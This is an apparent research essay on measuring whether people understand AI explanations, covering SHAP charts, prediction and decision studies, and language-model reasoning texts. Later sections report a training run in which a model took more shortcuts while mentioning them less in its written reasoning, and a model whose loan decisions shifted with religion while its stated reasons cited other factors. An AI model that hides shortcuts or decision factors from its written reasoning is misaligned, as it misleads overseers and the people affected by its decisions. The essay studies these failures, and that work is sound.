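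People practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Then everyone answered five questions about each of two new applicants without using a chatbot. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten questions. For people with SHAP charts, the four answerable questions asked for the top two factors and whether a factor's current value had helped or hurt. The other six asked what would happen if a factor increased, which single change would bring the score to 50, and how the system treated applicants in general.

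| Group with SHAP charts | Answerable questions | Out-of-scope questions | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 67.6% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 61.5% |
| Chatbot that also gave a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 76.0% |

Two of the overall figures don't match the separate figures for answerable and out-of-scope questions. With four answerable and six out-of-scope questions, the overall figures should be 44.3% for the chart alone and 71.6% for the full chatbot. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the separate figures are a better guide.

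On the out-of-scope questions, people with only a chart did about as well as random guessing (roughly 28%). Those with only the curves did worse, at 16.4%. Scores rose to 34.3% with the chatbot that stated the limits and to 60.6% with the full chatbot.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that a second explanation helps people see the limits of the first because the contrast between the two makes those limits clearer. They also cite research on teaching, which finds that people give up a misconception more readily when they learn both why it is wrong and what to believe instead. Their 2023 study already included the idea of pairing explanations to prevent misreading, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) developed it further. No group in the online experiment received a second explanation without the statement of limits, so the evidence that a second explanation is not enough by itself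 comes only from the nine interviews.

The comparison with the chart alone probably overstates what the chatbots would achieve in ordinary use. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and included suggested questions, some of which closely resembled those in the quiz. One suggested question was whether improving an applicant's on-time payment rate would increase their score. But both chatbot groups had these instructions, so the coaching doesn't easily explain why the full chatbot did better than the one that only stated the limits.

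### What ratings and ordinary questions miss

The two chatbots scored nearly the same on the four answerable questions, at 79.2% and 80.4%, but differed by 16 percentage points on the out-of-scope questions. A quiz with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference. The chart alone would also have looked reasonably successful on such a quiz, since people answered two thirds of those questions correctly. A company could have published the chart based on that result without learning that applicants were drawing unsupported conclusions about how to improve their scores.

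Ratings would not have revealed the problem either. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations, even though the full chatbot more than doubled the share of out-of-scope questions that people got right. With SHAP charts, the chatbot that only stated the limits lowered people's ratings of whether the explanation was "sufficiently detailed", which was reasonable because they had just learned what the chart left out. But a designer relying on that rating would have preferred the chart alone, which left people with more misconceptions. The full chatbot did not cause this drop, and people rated it as more useful than the chatbot that only stated the limits with both kinds of explanation.

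### Understanding or caution

Out-of-scope questions can reward caution. Someone who ticked "cannot tell" ten times without reading anything would score 60% on the credit quiz, which is higher than the average for people with only a chart and nearly as high as the average for the group whose chatbot stated the limits. In the 2023 study, answering this way would score 50%, while participants averaged about 46%. An overall score that mixes the two kinds of question is therefore hard to interpret.

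A simple way to check for caution is to compare how often people choose "cannot tell" when it is right with how often they choose it when it is wrong:

discrimination = share of out-of-scope questions answered "cannot tell" − share of answerable questions answered "cannot tell"

People who always choose "cannot tell", never choose it, or choose it at random score zero on average. In the 2023 study, participants chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times in eight. Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't using it as a lazy default, which seems right. But judging by the accuracy figures, only about 1.1 of those choices were correct. People therefore chose it for about 27% of the out-of-scope claims and 19% of the answerable ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points. Some of the correct choices probably also came from people who were merely unsure.

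The credit study gives better evidence of real understanding. The paper does not report how often people wrongly chose "cannot tell" on answerable questions, but that rate cannot exceed their error rate on those questions. The error rate was 19.6% for people using the full chatbot with SHAP charts, so their discrimination was at least 46 points. For people using the chart alone, discrimination was at most 29 points, even if none of them wrongly chose "cannot tell". Greater caution alone cannot explain this gap, and it would also have lowered scores on the answerable questions, which rose.

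Test-taking skill is harder to rule out. The quiz used the same five types of question for both applicants, so people could have learned that a SHAP chart shows only ranking and current effects, and applied that rule without knowing why it holds. A stricter test would include types of question that people had not encountered with the chatbot. It could also show the same person both kinds of explanation and ask identical questions about each. For example, "Which two factors had the biggest impact?" can be answered from a SHAP chart but not from the curves, so people could not pass by always being cautious or by memorising a list of suspicious questions.

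Researchers could also offer "don't know" as a separate answer from "can't say", so that someone who is lost can say so without getting credit for recognising the explanation's limits. The sample loan question that Small and colleagues drew up has both options, but the two later studies offered only a version of "can't say".

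## Whether people who can name the factors can also predict, correct and decide

A bank that quizzes its loan officers on the factors in its lending system may also want them to predict what the system will do with an unusual application, notice when it has made a mistake, and use its advice to make good decisions. Prediction is the easiest of these to compare with a factor quiz, because researchers can test both on the same system. Baer and colleagues asked the same participants both to describe the pattern that an AI supposedly used to classify curves and to predict how it would classify new ones.

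### Right predictions, wrong descriptions

Each curve's class depended on one peak or valley, which took up 15% of the line and could appear anywhere. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know which one mattered. The heatmap showed only its location, so people still had to work out for themselves what to look for there.

The researchers randomly assigned the 200 participants to heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They made the less accurate ones by sliding the highlighted region sideways, so that at 55% almost half of it lay on a meaningless stretch of the line. Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves, with heatmaps but without feedback, and finally described the pattern.

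| Heatmap | People | Average prediction accuracy | Described the right pattern | Described a wrong pattern | Described no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% correct | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% correct | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% correct | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% correct | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

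With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well and others stayed near chance, a difference the averages don't show. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Of these, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and two described none. The 11 who didn't describe the right pattern were not just guessing, because a guesser would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts.

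The link was stronger in the other direction, as 12 of the 14 people in this group who described the right pattern also predicted well. At 85%, though, only eight of the 17 who described it predicted well. A person who knows to look for a peak can still predict wrongly when the heatmap partly misses it. Baer and colleagues add that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description without showing full understanding.

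It is unclear what the 11 good predictors had learned. They may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words, in which case they would have done better on a multiple-choice question about the factors. Or they may have learned to match the shape under the highlighted region to a class without correctly understanding the AI's rule. That skill depends on the heatmap, so it might not work on a curve without one.

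Self-ratings were a poor guide to who could predict. Participants rated five statements, including one about whether they understood how the AI worked. Averaged across the four groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the 100% group, which saw fully correct heatmaps, and mostly near zero in the other groups. Even in the 55% group, 37% of participants agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% in the 100% group.

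In the 70% and 55% groups, accuracy varied from person to person by little more than it would have if everyone had guessed, which left almost no variation for the ratings to correlate with. The 85% group is more informative because some people in it did predict well, yet most of the correlations were still close to zero. But with 51 people, a correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way, so the experiment suggests but does not establish that ratings become uninformative as soon as explanations contain mistakes.

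### Right factors, no better predictions

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found a gap of the opposite kind. They invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, and asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine using it. Each situation the participants saw listed three factors, such as hours of sleep or planned exercise. Six of the nine factors could affect the advice, and the other three (mood, water and caffeine) never did.

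One group saw rule-based explanations, such as that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A second group saw two similar past situations with different advice, and a third saw no explanation. After 18 situations, everyone got 30 new ones without explanations. For each, they predicted the advice and then chose the factor that had determined it.

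People who had seen rules identified the decisive factor significantly more often than either of the other groups, but did not predict the advice significantly better. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in prediction, so the effect sizes are more informative. The type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in factor scores and about 6% of the variation in predictions. The 6% is inferred from the reported p-value, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both measures, evidently by mistake.

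This result is puzzling because each factor could push the dose in only one direction. Someone who knew that exercise had decided the advice, and that exercise lowers the dose, could have predicted a lower dose. Perhaps people remembered the factors and forgot the directions. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive, since even people without explanations identified the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most people may also have predicted as well as they could from common sense alone. In discussions afterwards, most participants who had seen explanations said they found them difficult to apply to new situations.

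The rules also made people feel they understood the system better. But across all participants, self-rated understanding correlated at only 0.19 with factor scores and almost zero with prediction scores.

### How each kind of question treats a wrong reason

Someone can predict the results of the lender's formula well for the wrong reason. Suppose each extra 10,000 dollars of income goes with two fewer debts, and the lender approves everyone who scores at or above the average. A loan officer who believes only income counts will predict approval for everyone with an above-average income. If we ignore past defaults and assume incomes and debts follow bell curves, her predictions will be correct about 77% of the time.

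She gets full credit for each of those answers on a prediction quiz but none on a factor question, because she has entirely missed the factor with the largest typical effect. To expose her mistake with predictions, a researcher would have to choose applicants whose income and debts point to opposite outcomes, such as a high earner with many debts. A random sample of applicants contains too few of these to lower her score much.

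Someone who can name the top factor gets full marks on a factor question even if they can't predict anything. People like the 11 in the curve experiment, who had a useful skill even if they misunderstood its basis, may get no marks. Whether these scoring errors matter depends on what the person has to do next.

### Predictions that are nearly right

Prediction questions become harder to mark when a system has many possible outputs. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people predict the next move of an AI that played an enlarged noughts and crosses. The board had 36 squares, so even someone with a fair idea of the AI's strategy would often pick the wrong square. If nearly everyone gets nearly every question wrong, a researcher can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

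Koujalgi and colleagues propose using the AI's own preferences to give partial credit. Their most detailed measure is called loss in value:

loss in value = AI's value for the move it chose − AI's value for the move the person predicted

In a later study of the same kind of game, a person's loss is the value of the AI's move minus the value of the move they predicted. A move's value is the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. If the AI chooses a square with a value of 40, someone who predicted a square with a value of 37 has a loss of 3, and someone who predicted one with a value of −10 has a loss of 50. Both would score zero if predictions were marked only right or wrong. If the AI rates two moves as equally good and picks one arbitrarily, someone who predicted the other has a loss of 0.

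That later study, *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025), compared two versions of an AI's explanations by having 69 participants predict 17 moves. Marking the predictions right or wrong showed a visible difference between the versions on one move, while measuring loss in value showed differences on six. Participants' comments suggested that the cause was a list of the AI's five favourite moves, which appeared only in the newer version. The previous turn's list was still a good guide on three of the six moves, but on the other three the game had changed, and people who relied on the old list did worse.

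Hamid and colleagues identified these six moves by looking at plots, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The measure also doesn't show why a prediction was close. A strong player who picks the best move will often have a small loss, even if she has learned nothing about this AI.

### From predictions to decisions

Someone who can predict a system's output still has to decide whether to accept it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether an explanation's results on a prediction task also hold when people make decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

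In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's recommendation. The researchers compared two explanations: photographs of four meals that the AI considered similar, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The list resembles a factor explanation because it shows what the AI based its answer on.

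| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| People who preferred it in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who preferred it in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

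The prediction task did not show that one explanation would help people catch the AI's mistakes more often. Photographs may make some mistakes easier to see. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could compare its examples with the meal in front of them. Preferences also reversed between the tasks, and people who made real decisions preferred the explanation with which they made more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

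Averaged over all the meals, people's decisions were not significantly better with one explanation than with another, and neither were their predictions. The two tasks gave different results for the quarter of cases in which the AI was wrong. Having a person involved is most useful in those cases, but each participant saw only a few of them with each explanation.

Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with recommendations and 74% when the recommendations came with explanations. Still, they would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation.

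Buçinca and colleagues think prediction tasks are misleading because they force people to study the explanation, whereas a person making a real decision can glance at the recommendation and move on. They found some support for this when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. Factor quizzes may have the same problem, because asking which factor counted most makes people look at the chart, and a loan officer with forty applications to process may never look at it.

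### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked the same people to predict and decide, whereas Buçinca's experiments used different people for each task. In their four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw one of four versions of the model or no model. The model used either two factors (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers made the two-factor and eight-factor models give the same rounded predictions for the typical apartments, so that only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

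| Version of the model | Average error in predicting the model | Average error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, visible weights | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Two factors, hidden weights | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight factors, visible weights | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight factors, hidden weights | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the small model's weights were much better at predicting its outputs but no better at estimating prices. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model with hidden weights, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that seeing how the admissions algorithm worked did not affect people's trust in it.

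The researchers then tested how people responded when the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the weights had the information to spot the problem, since they could see how much each bathroom added and that there were three. Yet on average they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not see the weights.

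A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. But in a third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. People who had already studied an apartment were more likely to have noticed that it was odd. They also had their own estimate in front of them when they made their final one. Participants in the earlier experiments had their guess at the model's prediction in front of them instead, and that guess may have pulled their answers towards it.

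The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and showed half of its 800 participants a one-line message that the apartment was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and those who didn't averaged $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. Seeing the weights therefore did harm even without a guess to pull people's answers upwards, and the message removed that harm. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

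People were worse at correcting the model when its weights were visible, but this doesn't show that understanding a model makes people worse at correcting it. The comparison pooled the two versions with visible weights and the two with hidden ones. People who saw the visible version with eight factors were the worst of all at predicting the model, so good predictions can't be what the two visible versions had in common. The experiments also didn't quiz people on the factors. They show that people can see the weights and fail to use them, which is a reason to doubt that a good factor score would have helped anyone correct the model.

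### Errors that factor knowledge cannot catch

A second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues shows why someone who knows all the factors might still miss a system's mistakes. Another 45 people used a version of the insulin system that gave wrong advice in a third of situations. This time they learned during practice whether each of their own decisions had been correct.

The faulty system used the right factors, and each affected the dose in the right direction, but some of its thresholds were too high. For example, the dose should have been higher above 26 degrees, but the system did not increase it for heat until the temperature passed 31. Someone who knew only that temperature mattered would have had no reason to object to the system's advice on a 28-degree day. To spot the error, they also needed to know the system's threshold and the correct one. A similar gap in knowledge may explain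 why the charts in Papantonis and Belle's salary experiment did not help people tell whether a prediction was correct.

Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly improved their decisions. The result for advice-following excludes one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and including that person would have changed the result. In the first experiment, which used the same two kinds of explanation, rules had clearly improved factor scores. A designer who had seen only those scores might have expected rules to improve decisions too.

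Larger collections of studies give little reason to expect that explanations generally improve decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations, provided in about half the studies, did not significantly improve the decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the value of AI support varies with the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors. Its first study reveals the AI's prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so researchers can see what the explanation adds.

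### Whether only decisions matter

If people can do well on factor questions, predictions or decisions without doing well on the others, a researcher might reasonably skip the factor questions and measure decisions. Guo and colleagues make the most careful case for this position, arguing that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves someone's expected performance on a specified task. They criticise evaluations that rely on stand-ins such as self-ratings or people's ability to predict a model's output, and their argument applies equally to factor questions.

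To specify a task, a researcher lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world and how likely each is, and a score for each combination of action and state. In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. She scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and 0.5 for not doing one. The most that any explanation could contribute is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

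R(∅) is the best average score for someone who knows only how common the disease is, and R(X) is the best for someone who makes perfect use of all the information about each patient. Using real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated the difference at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(∅). If the difference had been close to zero, testing explanations on this task would have been pointless.

They also prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the patient's data and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from both. An explanation can only help people use information they already have but can't fully process, so researchers have good reason to test explanations on real people.

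But some people need to know the factors themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found little benefit from visible weights in their experiments, but they list several reasons to show them. Policymakers may want to be sure that a model used in court does not rely on race or a proxy for it. Developers need to find faults, and the researchers themselves had used the visible weight on bathrooms to design their absurd apartment. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists reviewing a model's variables among the things people do with information about AI systems, alongside choosing between options and deciding whether to use the system at all.

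Guo and colleagues say that any use of an explanation can count as a decision task if there is a true state of the world and the person is uncertain about it. An audit of a lender's model fits that description. The state is whether the model relies on applicants' postcodes, and the auditor decides whether to report it. On this view, asking her which factors drive the model's outputs comes close to her actual task.

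This settles much of the dispute, though it makes the theorem about perfect reasoners less relevant to audits. The theorem assumes that the reasoner knows how explanations arise from the data and the prediction. An auditor examines a model because she doesn't know how it works, so an explanation can give her information that a list of applicants and decisions does not.

A prediction test would mislead an auditor. Nearly half of the good predictors in the curve experiment would have passed it and then reported the wrong pattern or none. A loan officer who has to decide when to overrule the system could name every factor correctly and still approve the wrong people because the system's thresholds are wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes ranking explanations separately for each purpose, always with a group that sees no explanation. The difference between these two jobs is a good argument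 for separate rankings.

An applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal can check whether the bank recorded her debts correctly if she learns that they counted against her. She could not do this if she had only learned to predict the bank's decisions. To know whether an appeal is worth making, she also has to know whether the corrected figure would change the result, and testing whether she knows this requires a counterfactual question. None of the experiments described here asked people to contest a decision or audit a system, so the claim that knowing the factors helps with either task rests on argument. There may also be a reason to tell her why she was refused even if she could not change the outcome, but this benefit would not show up in any measure of the quality of her decisions.

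## Asking what drove a language model's answer

A lender's formula uses a fixed list of factors. A bank could instead paste a whole loan application into a language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece, and ask it for a decision. The model receives the application as text, without separate fields for income or debts, and any part of that text might affect the decision, including the applicant's name, her spelling and the order in which she lists her debts. A researcher who asks participants which factor mattered most therefore can't give them a complete list to choose from.

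A language model can also write an account of how it reached its answer. Reasoning models do this before they answer, often at length, in text that reads like a person thinking aloud. This text is an unreliable answer key because it is one more output of the system and may leave out something that changed the decision.

### Which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of such a text affected what came later. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple maths problems each, which gave them 30 reasoning texts. By their definition, a later sentence causally depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one, and nothing else, changes the meaning of the later one. They built the answer key by making such deletions:

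1. They picked a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence.
2. They gave the model the problem and the rest of the text up to the target, and had it write the next sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's writing, so that any difference had to come from the deletion.
3. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a change, and a rating of 8 or more as no change. The researchers discarded everything in between.
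4. They restored the deleted sentence and repeated the process with a different one.

Each quiz question showed the text up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to find the only one whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target.

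Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 of these questions, with bonuses for high scorers. They averaged 29.0% correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After the correction for guessing, that average amounts to knowing about 5% of the answers. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

Levy and colleagues found no significant link between people's scores and their level of education, scientific background, use of AI or familiarity with reasoning texts. People who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right, and those who expected to do well did no better than the rest. But everyone had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show how people without one would do. Everyone also scored fairly close to chance, so luck could account for up to about half of the variation between people, which makes any real link harder to detect.

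On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, so they were not simply guessing. That shared answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants answered 37.8% of questions correctly on average for texts from DeepSeek-R1, but only 20.9% for texts from Qwen-3, which is below chance, so something about the Qwen-3 texts led them to wrong answers.

### Causes and reasons

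A participant who picked the sentence containing the 60 metres got the sprint question wrong, though most readers would say she had found the reason for the target sentence. The marking was fair, since participants were told to consider what would happen if a sentence were missing. But her mistake may not show that she misunderstood how the model solved the problem, because the answer key counts any change in the next sentence, even if the model would have written the original sentence one line later and reached the same answer.

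Another question shows the difference more clearly. The model had worked out the price of 16 glasses, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the sentence that calculated the discounted price, which is a sensible thing to check. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total instead of questioning its work.

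Perhaps the model was about equally likely to check its work or finish, so almost any small change could have changed which it did. With the randomness turned off, a model always writes the more likely continuation, so a tiny shift in probability can replace one sentence with a completely different one. Repeating the test many times with the randomness on would show whether the deletion made a large or negligible difference.

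If a stock phrase affects whether a model checks its work, someone who reads the text as an ordinary argument seems to have missed something they need to know about the model. But this supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim of a "fundamental gap". The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting what happens when one sentence is removed. They might still be good at identifying which facts the final answer depends on.

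Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss causes that work together. In a problem about sheep, the target was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most people chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This was wrong according to the answer key, but the text repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy did not remove the information. Repetition can't fully explain this, because the text also said twice that Seattle has 20 sheep, and deleting one of those copies did change the target.

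Researchers could delete sentences in pairs or larger groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty earlier sentences make 190 pairs. Deleting the sentence immediately before the target is also a problem, because the model will just write it again. Levy and colleagues therefore never offered that sentence as an option, although readers would often name it.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

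The participants had the right answer in front of them, but a reader is less likely to identify a factor that the model's reasoning never mentions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such factors in seven language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each suspected factor, they had a language model write two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without it. They reported the factor if it significantly shifted the decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

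Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, the model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by good creditworthiness in the approval.

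If a researcher used the reasons stated in the rejection as the answer key, a participant who named the debt ratio would be marked right and one who named religion would be marked wrong. For most applicants the first participant would have the better answer, since an effect of 3.7 points leaves the great majority of decisions unchanged. Arcuschin and colleagues also collected only one response to each version, so any single reversal could be due to chance. Their evidence for the effect of religion comes from the whole set of applications. But a quiz scored against the model's stated reasoning could never detect that effect, however many applications it covered.

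Training can make these omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

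This training run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the figures don't show how often Google's products omit something important. Even at the end of training, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. But a quiz that used its reasoning as the answer key would have marked more wrong answers right as training went on, and a reader could not have detected the change from the text. Whether a model's reasoning can serve as an answer key therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it, which the person writing the quiz usually can't check.

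### Predicting answers to altered questions

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer, rather than trust it, by checking how well it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed this measure, which it called "counterfactual simulatability". In its experiments, when people inferred an answer to a yes/no question from a model's explanation, the model gave that answer about 80% of the time.

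That figure doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because people might have predicted many of the answers without it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore asked 28 participants to predict answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, before and after reading its explanation. Participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered question.

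| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| A language model wrote a related question (average of three models) | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. People's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that rise may have come from considering the same question twice, but a researcher who measured only confidence would have greatly overestimated how useful the explanations were.

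The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the new question, but they could mislead when they included a detail that seemed relevant to it without settling it. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation distracting people from a prediction they might otherwise have got right.

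There is more encouraging evidence from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The predictors were five other language models. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

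If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 37%. They helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. But between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

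Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed in up to two factors, partly because they think changing one factor at a time misses interactions. This partly answers the objection about joint causes, but their study doesn't show that people would gain as much from the explanations. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, and random guesses on yes/no questions would match half the time.

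### What a quiz for a chat model would need

A researcher can ask about factors without a fixed list by naming a behaviour and an edit to the input, then asking whether the edit would change the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such questions automatically. In one case, a language model called Gemma explained a computer script containing a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 attempts. The correct answer to the factor question "Would renaming the inputs change the answer?" is therefore yes.

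The system tries 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour and collects 30 responses to each version. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. The wrong options are plausible because they come from explanations that the system selected for testing. Karvonen and colleagues also remove edits that change several things at once, and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording. A similar filter might have removed the question about "Okay, let's see."

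The system also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but this may be partly wrong, so the researchers base the answer key only on the measured effects of the edits. Reading the model's internal activity can't yet replace these experiments. When the researchers gave AI predictors three tools for reading it, none of the tools improved their answers.

The thresholds suit questions about one conversation, but they would miss small effects that matter across many people. A 3.7-point preference for applicants from minority religions would count as no effect, and 30 responses per version are too few to distinguish it from chance. A bank that wants to know whether its staff recognise such a preference needs a question about applicants in general, with an answer key based on thousands of paired applications like those of Arcuschin and colleagues.

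The quiz would also need a mix of questions where the model's written reasoning points to the right factor and questions where it points to the wrong one, so that people couldn't do well by always repeating the reasoning or always distrusting it. Karvonen and colleagues put their questions to AI models, so how well people would do on them is unknown.

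## What self-reported understanding measures, and when it agrees with a quiz

Researchers can ask people how well they think they understand a chat model in one sentence, while a quiz about the model needs an answer key that takes hundreds of test runs to produce. In several of the experiments described so far, these self-ratings were a poor guide to quiz scores, but in a few the two rose together. This is partly because of what people are asked to rate.

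### What the scales ask

The shortest scale is a single statement, such as "I understand the admission algorithm", with no definition of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" has more than one meaning in everyday English. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know how to operate the devices, not how short-range radio works. A loan officer might likewise agree that she understands the bank's system because she knows how to enter an application and read the result. If she then failed a quiz on the factors, her rating would look inflated, even though she had honestly answered a different question.

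Chromik and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by explaining three levels of their 7-point scale. A rating of 1 meant people thought they could name the factors available to the model and say what it predicts. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the factors, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of particular values and how factors interact. A factor quiz could check whether someone who chose 4 was right.

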